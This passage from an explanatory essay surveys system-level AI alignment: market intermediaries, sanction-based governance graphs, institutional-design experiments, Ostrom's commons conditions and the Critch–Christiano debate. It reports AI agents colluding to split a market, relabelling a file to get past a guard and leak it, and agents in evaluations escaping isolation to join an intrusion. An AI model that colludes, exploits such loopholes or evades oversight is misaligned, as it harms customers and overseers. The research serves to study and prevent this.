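- Democratic representatives, run by AI, that respond to events at the speed of other AI systems while drawing on the public's stated values.

Edelman's group is planning a "super negotiator" that would interview everyone with a stake in a dispute, including suppliers or neighbouring countries, and search for deals that the main parties had missed. In Edelman's example, the owner of an event space cares about sustainable farming, so the owner's agent might offer a discount to a group that runs farming workshops, which would leave both better off. Jim Rutt, who was interviewing Edelman, objected that a rival group's agent could invent a history of such workshops and support it with fake websites. Edelman agreed that the system would need ways to verify claims, but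 left that problem to the many researchers already working on it, so the proposal depends on their solving it.

### A market that pays for results

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) argues that four problems keep companies from selling the outcomes customers want, such as better health or more learning, so they sell subscriptions or hours of work instead. Such outcomes are expensive to measure. A large company won't negotiate separately with millions of customers. One person's benefit often depends on other people's, as when friends go to a concert together. And the company controls the data on what its product does.

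A market intermediary would be an AI agent that buys on behalf of many people and pays suppliers according to results. In the institute's example of car repair, the intermediary would ask drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good, then group drivers with similar cars and invite bids from garages. Each garage would name a minimum and a maximum price, and receive more if the cars ran well for an agreed period. The intermediary would check the results, use them when awarding later contracts, and arrange finance for garages waiting to be paid.

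Similar contracts already exist. Some airlines pay for maintenance according to whether their aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay providers according to patients' health. The institute says these contracts work where the benefit is easy to measure and verify and both sides start with similar information. It expects AI to create the same conditions for outcomes that now require long interviews to assess.

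Suppose 10,000 people use an AI tutor that normally costs $20 a month. Their intermediary offers the company $15 per person, plus up to $10 in proportion to the share of users who reach their learning goals. If a version of the tutor designed to maximise time online helps 30% of them reach their goals, the company receives $18 per person. A version designed to teach well helps 70% and brings in $22. The company would earn an extra $40,000 a month from the second version, so it has a reason to build it, provided that users are willing to pay more for success.

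A reader of the institute's post pointed out that results often depend on things a supplier can't control. A gym, for example, can't make its members turn up or eat well. Payment by results could also tempt the tutoring company to recruit quick learners instead of teaching better, although an intermediary could limit this by choosing the groups itself.

A successful intermediary would also have a lot of power over both sides. The institute suggests that intermediaries be audited non-profits with open assessment methods, and that several compete in each market. Edelman says that concentration of power is the danger his group thinks about most, and that the group may not be prepared for it.

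The institute planned to test an intermediary for social events with 200 people in the summer of 2025, and in August it was looking for testers for an app. It doesn't appear to have published any results. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models, but reply that early projects such as Moral Graph Elicitation show the approach is viable. But those projects test only single layers of the stack. Nobody has yet shown that a value recorded at the bottom is preserved as it passes through a company and a market, which is the central promise of full-stack alignment.

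### Is a structure for values neutral?

A theory of what counts as a value may favour some people's values over others'. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from research on education, health and inequality that systems which structure how people interact are never neutral. When Rutt raised this problem, Edelman proposed testing whether the model can express values and norms that people already recognise, but not things that nobody would call a value.

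The test would catch an obvious omission, but somebody still has to choose the examples. Klingefjord and colleagues class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and look for the value behind it, such as learning from people with more wisdom. A devout person could object that obedience is itself part of living well. Similarly, someone who says that abortion is murder is making a claim about what people owe to the foetus, which a card about helping the girl find good mentors leaves out. Participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to her, so their agreement shows little about whether they could agree on abortion law.

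Klingefjord and colleagues have some supporting evidence. People whose first messages sounded highly ideological were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Edelman and colleagues add that preferences aren't neutral either, because somebody has to choose the options people are asked about. That is a good reason to prefer a structure that people can inspect and contest, but it doesn't make the structure impartial. The risk of bias is greatest in the proposed democratic uses, where an AI representative might dismiss a political demand as a slogan.

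### Why would a profitable company use it?

Better information about values doesn't give a company a reason to act on it. The landlords' agents could know exactly what a secure home means to each tenant and still charge $1,300. They might even use that knowledge to work out who would pay more.

Rutt illustrated the problem to Edelman with breakfast cereal. Once one company sells more by adding sugar, its rivals have to do the same, and executives can profit from the higher share price before any harm affects them. Edelman replied that such races look efficient only because the market measures what people buy and not what they want from life. He would eventually replace both consumer and investment markets with mechanisms that understand people's values. He would start in "early markets", where a company gains from adopting the system, and sell that company groups of customers large enough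 to justify a special contract.

This reply works when customers can outbid whoever profits from the harm. In the tutoring example, the better design earned an extra $4 per person. If advertising earned the company an extra $5 per person on the version that maximises time online, the company would still choose that version, however accurately the intermediary measured learning.

Pooling customers can help even without a theory of values. Suppose an intermediary for the tenants offers one landlord 100 households on a one-year contract at $1,250. The landlord would earn $45,000 a month instead of $40,000, and the other landlords couldn't win those tenants back during the year by matching the cut. That might break the pattern that holds rents up. The intermediary's advantage would come from bargaining power, so it would need to know only that tenants want cheaper flats.

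Competition between AI providers might also help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a market of misaligned providers can serve a user well if some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own, even when no single provider's goals do. This condition is easier to meet when providers are more varied, but it may fail when they all share the same bias. For example, if every provider earns money from users' attention, any mix of their goals will still reward holding that attention.

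Even a technology that people adopt willingly may not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who use AI to bind themselves to cooperate. The AI makes their promises credible, so people who would cooperate only if others did become willing to cooperate. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so their share of the population grows until nobody uses the AI. The outcome can be better if people are free to refuse to deal with one another. The model concerns individuals rather than companies, but it lends some support to Rutt's suggestion, which Edelman welcomed, to begin with self-governing communities such as the Mennonites.

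Governments could also change which products are most profitable. The institute argues that regulation and redistribution centralise power and only treat the effects of bad incentives. A reader of its proposal replied that well-designed redistribution can correct the incentives by making harmful activities more expensive and subsidising beneficial ones. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that works against human interests, with thick models to help identify it. In the tutoring example, a tax of $2 per person on the version that maximises time online would reduce its monthly earnings from $23 to $21, below the $22 from the version that teaches well. The company would then have a reason to switch, but only after a government had defined the harm, measured it and passed the tax, a slow process that full-stack alignment was meant to speed up.

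## Designing rules and institutions for AI agents

The tax on attention-seeking tutors would make the company switch products regardless of what its managers cared about. Some researchers want to make AI agents safe in the same way, through the rules they act under, so that safety depends less on any one agent's values.

In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn a different goal from the intended one, or override its safety rules when they get in its way. Well-behaved models may also drift into collusion with one another. The researchers ask which environments make compliance each agent's best response, rather than which training produces compliant models.

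The reasoning comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. An institution changes an agent's payoff for an action a from u(a) to:

u(a) − S(a)

S(a) is the sanction for that action. If the sanction for breaking a rule exceeds the most any agent could gain by breaking it, no agent acting alone profits from the violation. The fine of 2 for overfishing worked this way. The agents could have any goals, as long as the sanction made those goals harder to achieve.

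### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues put the rules into a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the four-state version, an agent is active, warned, fined or suspended. Each move has a trigger, such as a suspicious pattern of prices, and a waiting time before it can happen to the same agent again. Agents can return to good standing, for instance by earning credits for good behaviour after a fine.

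Two programs run the graph. The "Oracle" checks public records of agents' actions against the rules, and the "Controller" imposes sanctions. The Controller can take only the actions listed in the published rules, and it logs each one. Every rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and the consequence of not complying. An instruction in a prompt has no such consequence attached, so an agent can ignore it without penalty.

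The designer chooses how many states to include. If the only states were "active" and "suspended", an agent would get the same penalty for setting an odd price as for joining a cartel. Extra states allow a more proportionate response but are harder to calibrate and check.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that their approach scales better. Checking every pair in a population of 1,000 agents for bad interactions would take 499,500 tests, whereas a regulator would need to verify the graph only once and then track each agent's standing. But this assumes that the triggers and sanctions will also work on agents that arrive later. The graph could fail to deter an agent that had more to gain from a violation than the first thousand, or was better at hiding one.

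### Two firms dividing a market

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph on a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. They built on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language models ran two firms that each made two products.

The settings of that earlier experiment show why the firms might collude. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit the two firms make of it. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each sells both products at about $63 and earns about $1,444 per round. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800.

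Dividing the market is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring it:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the sanction's expected cost, and Δπ is the gain from collusion. The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or $630 for a firm earning $1,800. If each fine covered a single round, the lowest fine would have to apply to about 56% of colluding rounds to cancel the gain, while the highest, 100% of the profit, would have to apply to about 20%.

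The experiment compared three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion written into each agent's instructions, and the governance graph. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two models, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and is higher the more each firm specialises in one product and the more each product comes from a single firm.

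| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 6% |

The graph reduced the score in all six pairings, but it seldom prevented trouble from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the agents seem to have learned from penalties as they went.

The result is weaker evidence that customers benefited. The Oracle's triggers for penalties included specialisation and market concentration, the same two features that make up the collusion score. Total profits fell by 16%, but partly because of the fines themselves. Agents under the graph also received a notice each round about their standing, the penalties and how to recover. Agents under the written ban did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of this extra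 information.

### When a written rule was enough

Written rules did much better in Abdullah X (2026), *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a set of experiments with 5,280 episodes. In the main experiment, an agent at one organisation holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. Sending the file to a rival organisation earns 10 points but breaks the rules unless the agent first gets approval, which reduces the reward to 9. Keeping the work in-house earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the episode. When agents had no rule to follow, violations rose from 0% to 21% as the in-house reward fell from 10 to 2.

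Abdullah X tested six arrangements with four models, giving 384 episodes for each:

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Brief written rule | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| Guard program that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) |
| Guard program that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

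The guard that checked labels had a loophole that let an agent relabel the file so it looked unrestricted and then send it out. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 committed the remaining four. The other two models never used the loophole.

The two arrangements with no violations were safe for different reasons. Under the detailed written rule, no agent tried to send the file improperly. Under the guard that checked original permissions, agents tried in 51 episodes. The guard stopped them every time, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the task legitimately. A developer who looked only at the violation rate would miss how much the second arrangement depended on the guard. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

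A written rule probably worked here and failed in the Cournot market partly because this one was easier to obey. It stated that relabelling a file did not lift the restriction, and it directed the agent to an approved route that lost it only one point. The ban on collusion applied to a pattern that two firms create together over many rounds, and giving up that pattern would cost each firm about a fifth of its profit in the example above. Only one agent made decisions in the file experiment, so it provides little evidence about rules for groups.

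### Rules that backfire

In Abdullah X's other main task, a group of four agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent could see what all four tasks needed before requesting an amount. If the requests totaled more than 100, the system scaled them down proportionally. No agent could get credit for a request above 30, but only some agents were told that number.

Showing agents the cap of 30 made some of them treat it as a target. When agents were told to serve their own principal, requests for exactly 30 by agents that needed less rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 decisions once the cap was shown. When agents were told to maximise the welfare of the whole group, such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both figures to 0.

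These effects are small, but even a few such requests can cause waste. Suppose four tasks need 30, 25, 20 and 20 units. If the agents request what they need, the total is 95 and everyone gets enough. If all four ask for 30, each receives 25, which leaves the largest task 5 units short while the two smallest each have 5 more than they need. A regulator who publishes a limit therefore has reason to publish the limit's purpose too.

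Telling agents to maximise everyone's welfare could also lower efficiency. With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini used the shared resource at 99.7% efficiency when each agent served its own principal, but at only 82.5% under this instruction. Some agents reasoned that they should request enough to cover other agents' tasks too. Abdullah X found this pattern after the main analysis and presents it as a hypothesis for further testing.

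The wording of a rule can also single out one agent for harm. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the rule for what happens after a failure. Three agents decide how much of their resources to pay into a common fund. If the fund falls short, the rule may remove one of them. Removal represents a penalty such as a shutdown. In one case the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents could cover that, but if the rule removes the poorest agent, they can keep their money and let that agent be removed.

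In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was removed 81% of the time when the rule named it as the loser, but 22% of the time when the text left out who would lose and the payoffs stayed the same. Hiding the target was less effective over three rounds. The poorest agent was then removed 65% of the time, because agents could infer the rule from the first removal.

Chen's comparison of seven models challenges the claim that a regulator needs to verify a rule only once. Removing the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 9% of agents removed, but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% removed. Chen therefore recommends retesting the rules whenever the model, the prompt or the available resources change. The games are very simple, but they show that a rule's safety can depend on which model is subject to it.

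### Ostrom's conditions and Törnberg's principles

The richest source of ideas about such rules is the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* identified eight conditions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as features that lasting commons tend to share and failed ones tend to lack:

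- Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- People affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
- Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users have an accessible way to settle disputes.
- Higher authorities recognise the users' right to organise themselves.
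- Large systems are governed in layers, with smaller groups inside larger ones.

Petter Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026) combines Ostrom's work with research on how groups reach reliable conclusions. It proposes seven principles and illustrates them with a scientific community of AI agents. The last column of the table below pairs each principle with the nearest of Ostrom's conditions.

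| Törnberg's principle | Example in AI science | Nearest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Clear terms for taking part |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their role through good performance, and authors can appeal | Monitoring and dispute settlement |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others judge its importance | None |
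| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | None |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replications, and the record marks discredited claims | Dispute settlement, in part |
| Human direction | People set the goals and agents choose the methods | Layered governance, in part |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules by experiment and revise them | Users can change the rules |

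Some of the gaps reflect differences between people and AI agents. Ten reviewers that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so they may be a weaker check than ten villagers inspecting a fishing ground. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds that Ostrom's conditions don't cover how members learn a group's values or how anyone certifies their abilities. A society of agents can't rely on families and long acquaintance for much of this, as a village can.

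Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them on matched populations. Researchers would give the same models the same tasks and resources under different rules, perhaps compulsory reviewing in one population and voluntary reviewing in another. Such comparisons are rarely possible between human societies, which differ in their people and history as well as their rules. Researchers would measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within its mandate, because a rule could increase both discoveries and unauthorised coordination.

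They would also look for practices that agents develop without a rule. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, divided up tasks, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

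Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles, with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. The paper presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it, so the programme is still a proposal.

### Why agents are not like fishermen

The boundaries and penalties Ostrom described work because people can identify one another. A fisherman banned for a season loses a season's income, but the owner of a suspended agent may be able to register a copy of it the same day. Reputation fails for the same reason if an agent can change its identity.

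The usual remedy, as in the sandbox economy, is to tie each agent to a responsible owner or operator. Törnberg and *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) both propose this. A penalty then matters if someone can find the owner and the owner has something to lose. When an agent keeps no memory or its operator ignores warnings, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) treats sanctions as containment. Slowing a faulty agent limits the damage it can do, even if neither the agent nor its operator learns anything.

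It is less clear whether sanctions deter agents. Pierucci and colleagues accept that AI may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that help to keep people honest, so they rely entirely on formal penalties. The Cournot agents responded to fines, but they had been told to maximise profit, which fines reduce. An agent whose real goal was unrelated to money could ignore a fine.

Ruan and Zhang describe a 2025 study that repeated one of Ostrom's experiments with language models. The models used a shared resource with 100% efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only talk, although talk alone often helps people. Ruan and Zhang also cite Ostrom's finding that people comply more with rules they make themselves, and they designed an experiment with up to 1,000 agents that includes having agents make their own laws. The human evidence is mixed.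 Abatayo and Lynham (2016) found that people who couldn't communicate took as much from a shared resource under rules they had chosen as under identical rules imposed on them.

Like cooperative skill, Ostrom's conditions can help a group at outsiders' expense. The four landlords could meet most of them, since they know who owns the flats, watch one another's rents and punish anyone who lowers theirs. Landlords who governed themselves this way would be a cartel, unless the tenants counted among the people affected by the rules.

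### What the rules leave out

Even a fair rule-maker can't foresee everything. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute something, but if nobody can observe effort, each may still do the minimum. They prove that when rules can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions, some welfare is lost whatever the rules are. The proof assumes that in some of these situations no available rule makes the best action a stable choice for self-interested agents. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the result matters only to the extent that real agents face such situations. Huang and colleagues think they are common, because many contracts are too costly or technically difficult to enforce.

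Their solution is to build agents that also care about others. Each agent maximises:

own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group

In the fishing game, if the rival holds back, an agent gets 3 + 6λ by holding back and 4 + 4λ by overfishing. If the rival overfishes, it gets 0 + 4λ by holding back and 1 + 2λ by overfishing. In both cases, holding back is better once λ exceeds one half. An agent with λ above that threshold would hold back without the threat of a fine, even where no inspector was watching. In simulations of shared resources, Huang and colleagues found that such agents preserved the resource more often than selfish ones under every type of contract they tested.

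But selfish agents can exploit agents of this kind, so each agent needs some way to verify the other's character. *CoopEval* (2026) also warns that prompting or training a model to be prosocial may not withstand real incentives. In experiments described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas when nothing in the rules supported cooperation. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) notes that an agent may cooperate because it benefits or because it values others, and proposes experiments in which the two motives would lead to different choices. The distinction matters most where enforcement is weak, since an agent that cooperates only for its own benefit has no reason to continue once the benefit disappears.

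### Who writes the rules?

A governance graph could work as well for the landlords as for the tenants. If the landlords wrote the rules, they could ban rent cuts, and a $6,000 fine would exceed the $5,000 a landlord gains in the first month of undercutting the others. Pierucci and colleagues define the aim of system-level alignment as making agents behave "according to the preferences of the human modellers", which does not specify who those modellers are or whom they answer to.

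Writing the rules for a group of AI agents is a form of power, though it may not look like one. Chen notes that whoever sets up the group decides who bears the loss when the agents fail. In the experiment with GPT-5.1, one sentence was enough to direct that loss at the weakest member.

Supporters can reply that a published graph is easier for outsiders to inspect than a trained model. Ruan and Zhang would also divide power. In AgentCity, agents write the working rules, fixed software carries them out, and people judge disputes. Only people can change the foundational rules. Ruan and Zhang argue that if most owners are reasonable and each agent answers to its owner, the whole population will act in line with human intentions. The landlords' town is a counterexample, because every agent there answers to a law-abiding owner and the tenants still overpay.

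Törnberg acknowledges the danger of capture and wants independent appeals, with human authority that is accountable to the people it affects. Experiments can't supply that authority, because they can show whether agents keep to a goal but not whether anyone had the right to set it. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a method for identifying whether an organisation's choices follow the reasoning of a market, a state or a profession. This could reveal, for example, that a company adopted a rule to save money or to head off regulation, though it wouldn't give anyone the power to change the rule.

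In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into agent institutions as long as they bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually design and run those institutions. Permission to read the graph would not give the tenants that say, so they would also need a vote on what counts as a violation, or a regulator who could strike out a rule against cutting rents.

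## The case for aligning single models first

Many alignment researchers put single models first, partly because system-level fixes still need software that does what its users intend. A regulator who removed a rule against cutting rents, for example, would still need reliable software to watch the market. Some researchers also make a stronger claim, that most of the disasters described in the system-level literature could happen only if single-model alignment had already failed.

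The fullest public argument about this took place in 2021, in comments on Andrew Critch's production web, the story of automated companies that escape human control. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed with Critch that people would handle most dangers better if they could more easily reach deals that benefit everyone. But he thought alignment was the better place for technical effort, for three reasons:

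1. Stories like the production web would mostly end well if single-model alignment worked well.
2. In these stories, people accept less alignment in return for speed or profit. Research that makes alignment cheaper means they give up less of it.
3. Coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people. Studying how existing people and institutions coordinate is therefore generally more useful than research on multi-agent learning or computational social choice.

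### Why would an aligned company ruin its owners?

In the production web scenario, the companies' shareholders die along with everyone else, which Christiano called the main mystery of the story. An aligned company would automate, trade and invest as hard as any other, but on its shareholders' behalf. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. It would also tell the board what was happening.

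Critch answered that the software was obeying its boards, which had told it to stop consulting them. Christiano did not accept that this made the software aligned. To him, a system that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

The disagreement was partly about the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If a system makes the right choice 99.99% of the time, the chance that it gets 10,000 independent choices right is about 37%, and for a million choices it is practically zero. This matters most when a single mistake is irreversible, because a company that notices and corrects its errors can survive many of them.

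Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano really disagree about how much work it takes to check that a system still serves its board. If a small team can do this in a couple of days, Critch is right that competition is the main reason for skipping it. But Christiano is right that the difficulty lies in alignment itself if the check requires a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system.

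Christiano's argument is strongest when the disaster harms the people the AI works for. It doesn't apply to the tenants in the landlords' town, because their landlords gain from their losses.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Critch conceded that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to sacrifice it. But he objected that trillion-dollar companies were already trying to make their systems do what they wanted, so one more researcher would add little. He thought the same person could contribute more to the neglected problem of how companies and countries strike bargains. He wasn't asking Christiano or other established alignment researchers to change jobs.

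Critch's most important reply is that he expects companies to stop improving their AI systems and deploy them once they are reliable enough to maintain or increase the companies' competitive advantage. Society may need much more reliability than that to keep people safe.

Suppose an accident with a company's AI would cost the company $10 million and other people $90 million. A safer version reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, but costs an extra $500,000 a year. Switching would reduce average accident costs by $1 million a year, but the company would save only $100,000 of that, so it keeps the riskier version. If research cut the extra cost to $50,000, the company would switch, as Christiano's argument predicts. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would also make it switch, even at an extra cost of $500,000.

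Christiano didn't trust commercial incentives either. He expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job and passed the best audits people could understand. Unlike Critch, he concluded that if companies will stop too early, outside alignment researchers have more to add. He also pointed out that few people worked on the problem in 2021, that research fields are hard to expand quickly, and that AI might advance too fast for anyone to start late.

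Anthropic's safety policy offers some recent support for Critch. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version separates what the company will do by itself from what it wants all developers to be required to do. It is unclear how far Anthropic would follow the stricter rules if its rivals didn't. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict biological filters. A company can evidently do more than competition requires, but the two-part policy suggests that it may not do everything it thinks necessary unless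 others do too.

The disagreement also depends on how much a company loses by caring about people. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his case stronger. Critch replied that companies devoted to production might gain an early lead by cooperating unusually well with each other, since their goals are simple and similar. Christiano asked why rival firms would share anything that helped their competitors. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but companies that cared about people could make the same deal.

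### Would AI systems coordinate as people do?

Critch thought Christiano's third point underestimated technical work that helps people cooperate. His example was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. He saw it as a new way to cooperate that came from a technical insight, and he thought more such insights were worth looking for. The two were closer on multi-agent learning than they appear in this exchange, since Critch had ranked that field well below computational social choice.

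The differences between AI agents and Ostrom's fishermen give Critch's view some support. Knowledge of human institutions is still a good starting point, but someone has to test whether each lesson applies to AI agents.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument about states. He argued that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China could force a slowdown, since by his figures they accounted for more than 40% of the world economy. Aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders that an uncontrolled race could kill them too. He thought reasonably effective single-model alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch still put the chance of human extinction this century through a race between cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

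Another participant described a war that advisers like Shulman's might fail to prevent, in which military AI systems sincerely advise their leaders to make automatic threats because they misjudge how the other side will respond. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems so bad at forecasting. His argument therefore depends on advisers being competent as well as loyal, and on leaders being able to tell whether their advisers are both.

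### Could aligned AI design the cooperation itself?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended the argument in the same discussion. If people can align one capable system, they can ask it to design agents that cooperate better. Even agents that weren't built to cooperate would have a reason to change themselves if they thought others might do the same. Kosoy therefore considered it plausible, though not certain, that solving single-model alignment would largely solve cooperation as well. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives in Critch's story didn't simply negotiate the agreement that every board wanted.

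This delegation argument is a strong reason not to spend years on problems that aligned AI will soon solve in a week. But it works only if that help arrives in time. In Critch's story, the boards give up their meetings before anyone has brokered an agreement. Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Shulman also expected aligned AI to do the technical work on cooperation, but thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing it.

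Companies may also build AI that is excellent at profitable work but poor at redesigning institutions. The success of a redesign takes years to measure, so developers have fewer results to train the AI on.

The hardest problem for the argument is whose AI designs the institution. If the landlords asked their four agents for a better institution, perfectly aligned agents would design a more stable cartel. Delegation produces cooperation that serves the tenants only if the tenants, or someone who answers to them, can also delegate.

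### Rohin Shah's judgement in 2021 and 2026

In 2021, Rohin Shah, who now directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano. He noted that both stories depend on failures of coordination and alignment, and that removing either failure would make them much less plausible. He guessed that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good working on alignment than on coordination. He thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than this difference, and later said Critch had convinced him that the ranking was not a very important question. Critch welcomed this but still objected that almost everyone worried about extinction was working on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation.

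By 2026, Shah was also paying attention to groups of agents. According to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, Shah believes that the mass arrival of agents that take instructions from other agents creates a new class of risk. In June that year, Google DeepMind announced a joint fund for research on multi-agent safety, and its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that the company had spent the past decade on individual models.

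His order of priorities has changed less. "The first line of defense is always to align the AI systems," he told a reporter that month, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), though he wanted further layers behind it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe a programme devoted almost entirely to single models, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and to supervise systems more capable than their overseers. The programme's clearest change is a shift towards aligning current Gemini models, which Shah and Farquhar expect to carry over to the models that will soon speed up AI research.

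In the interview reproduced in *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah says he usually plans three months to five years ahead. Large populations of agents now fall within that period, which may be why he has added them to his concerns but does not rank them first.

### Would a loyal adviser's warning be enough?

The same dispute resumed in 2025 over gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the problem would not threaten humanity's existence if single-model alignment were solved. He argued that people who run companies and governments would ask their AI what a new arrangement would lead to. If it honestly told them they would lose control, they would choose something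 else out of self-interest. Shareholders could vote and courts could intervene, so some people would keep their power even without a grand agreement.

Kulveit answered that this overstates how freely leaders act today. A chief executive or prime minister already has to serve the institution's needs, and often comes to believe in them. He imagined a loyal AI adviser confirming that its user was losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The adviser would then say it couldn't help destabilise the government, because this was illegal and other AI systems were watching. It would offer mental health advice instead.

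David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and the more powerful one survives each week. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. Krueger expects Team A to survive, with its people no longer in control.

Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could make every decision at full speed and still let people choose how to spend the proceeds. Keeping people alive would also be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's output. He then estimated what would happen if alignment were unsolved and one company, B, had to delay to work on it. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and the leader takes everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If it pauses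 for a month, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with aligned AI one time in six.

Greenblatt sees this as a one-time burden for B, whereas Krueger expects safety to remain a burden. The difference matters a great deal in the model. With the same 50% chance of success, a two-month delay would leave B with one chance in twelve, and a three-month delay would leave it with none.

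Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) adds an economic argument. People may stop earning wages, but some will own the companies and data centres, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if truthful assistants warned them, especially since such a small group could reach an agreement. The process would be slow enough for people to respond as they learned more. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

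Davidson also built the best case he could for the other side. In it, AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and about 20 leading companies compete to sell them. Truthful assistants are available, but customers prefer ones that flatter them and play down the danger. The people who use the truthful ones become a shrinking minority. Their warnings come in time, but others treat them as an attack.

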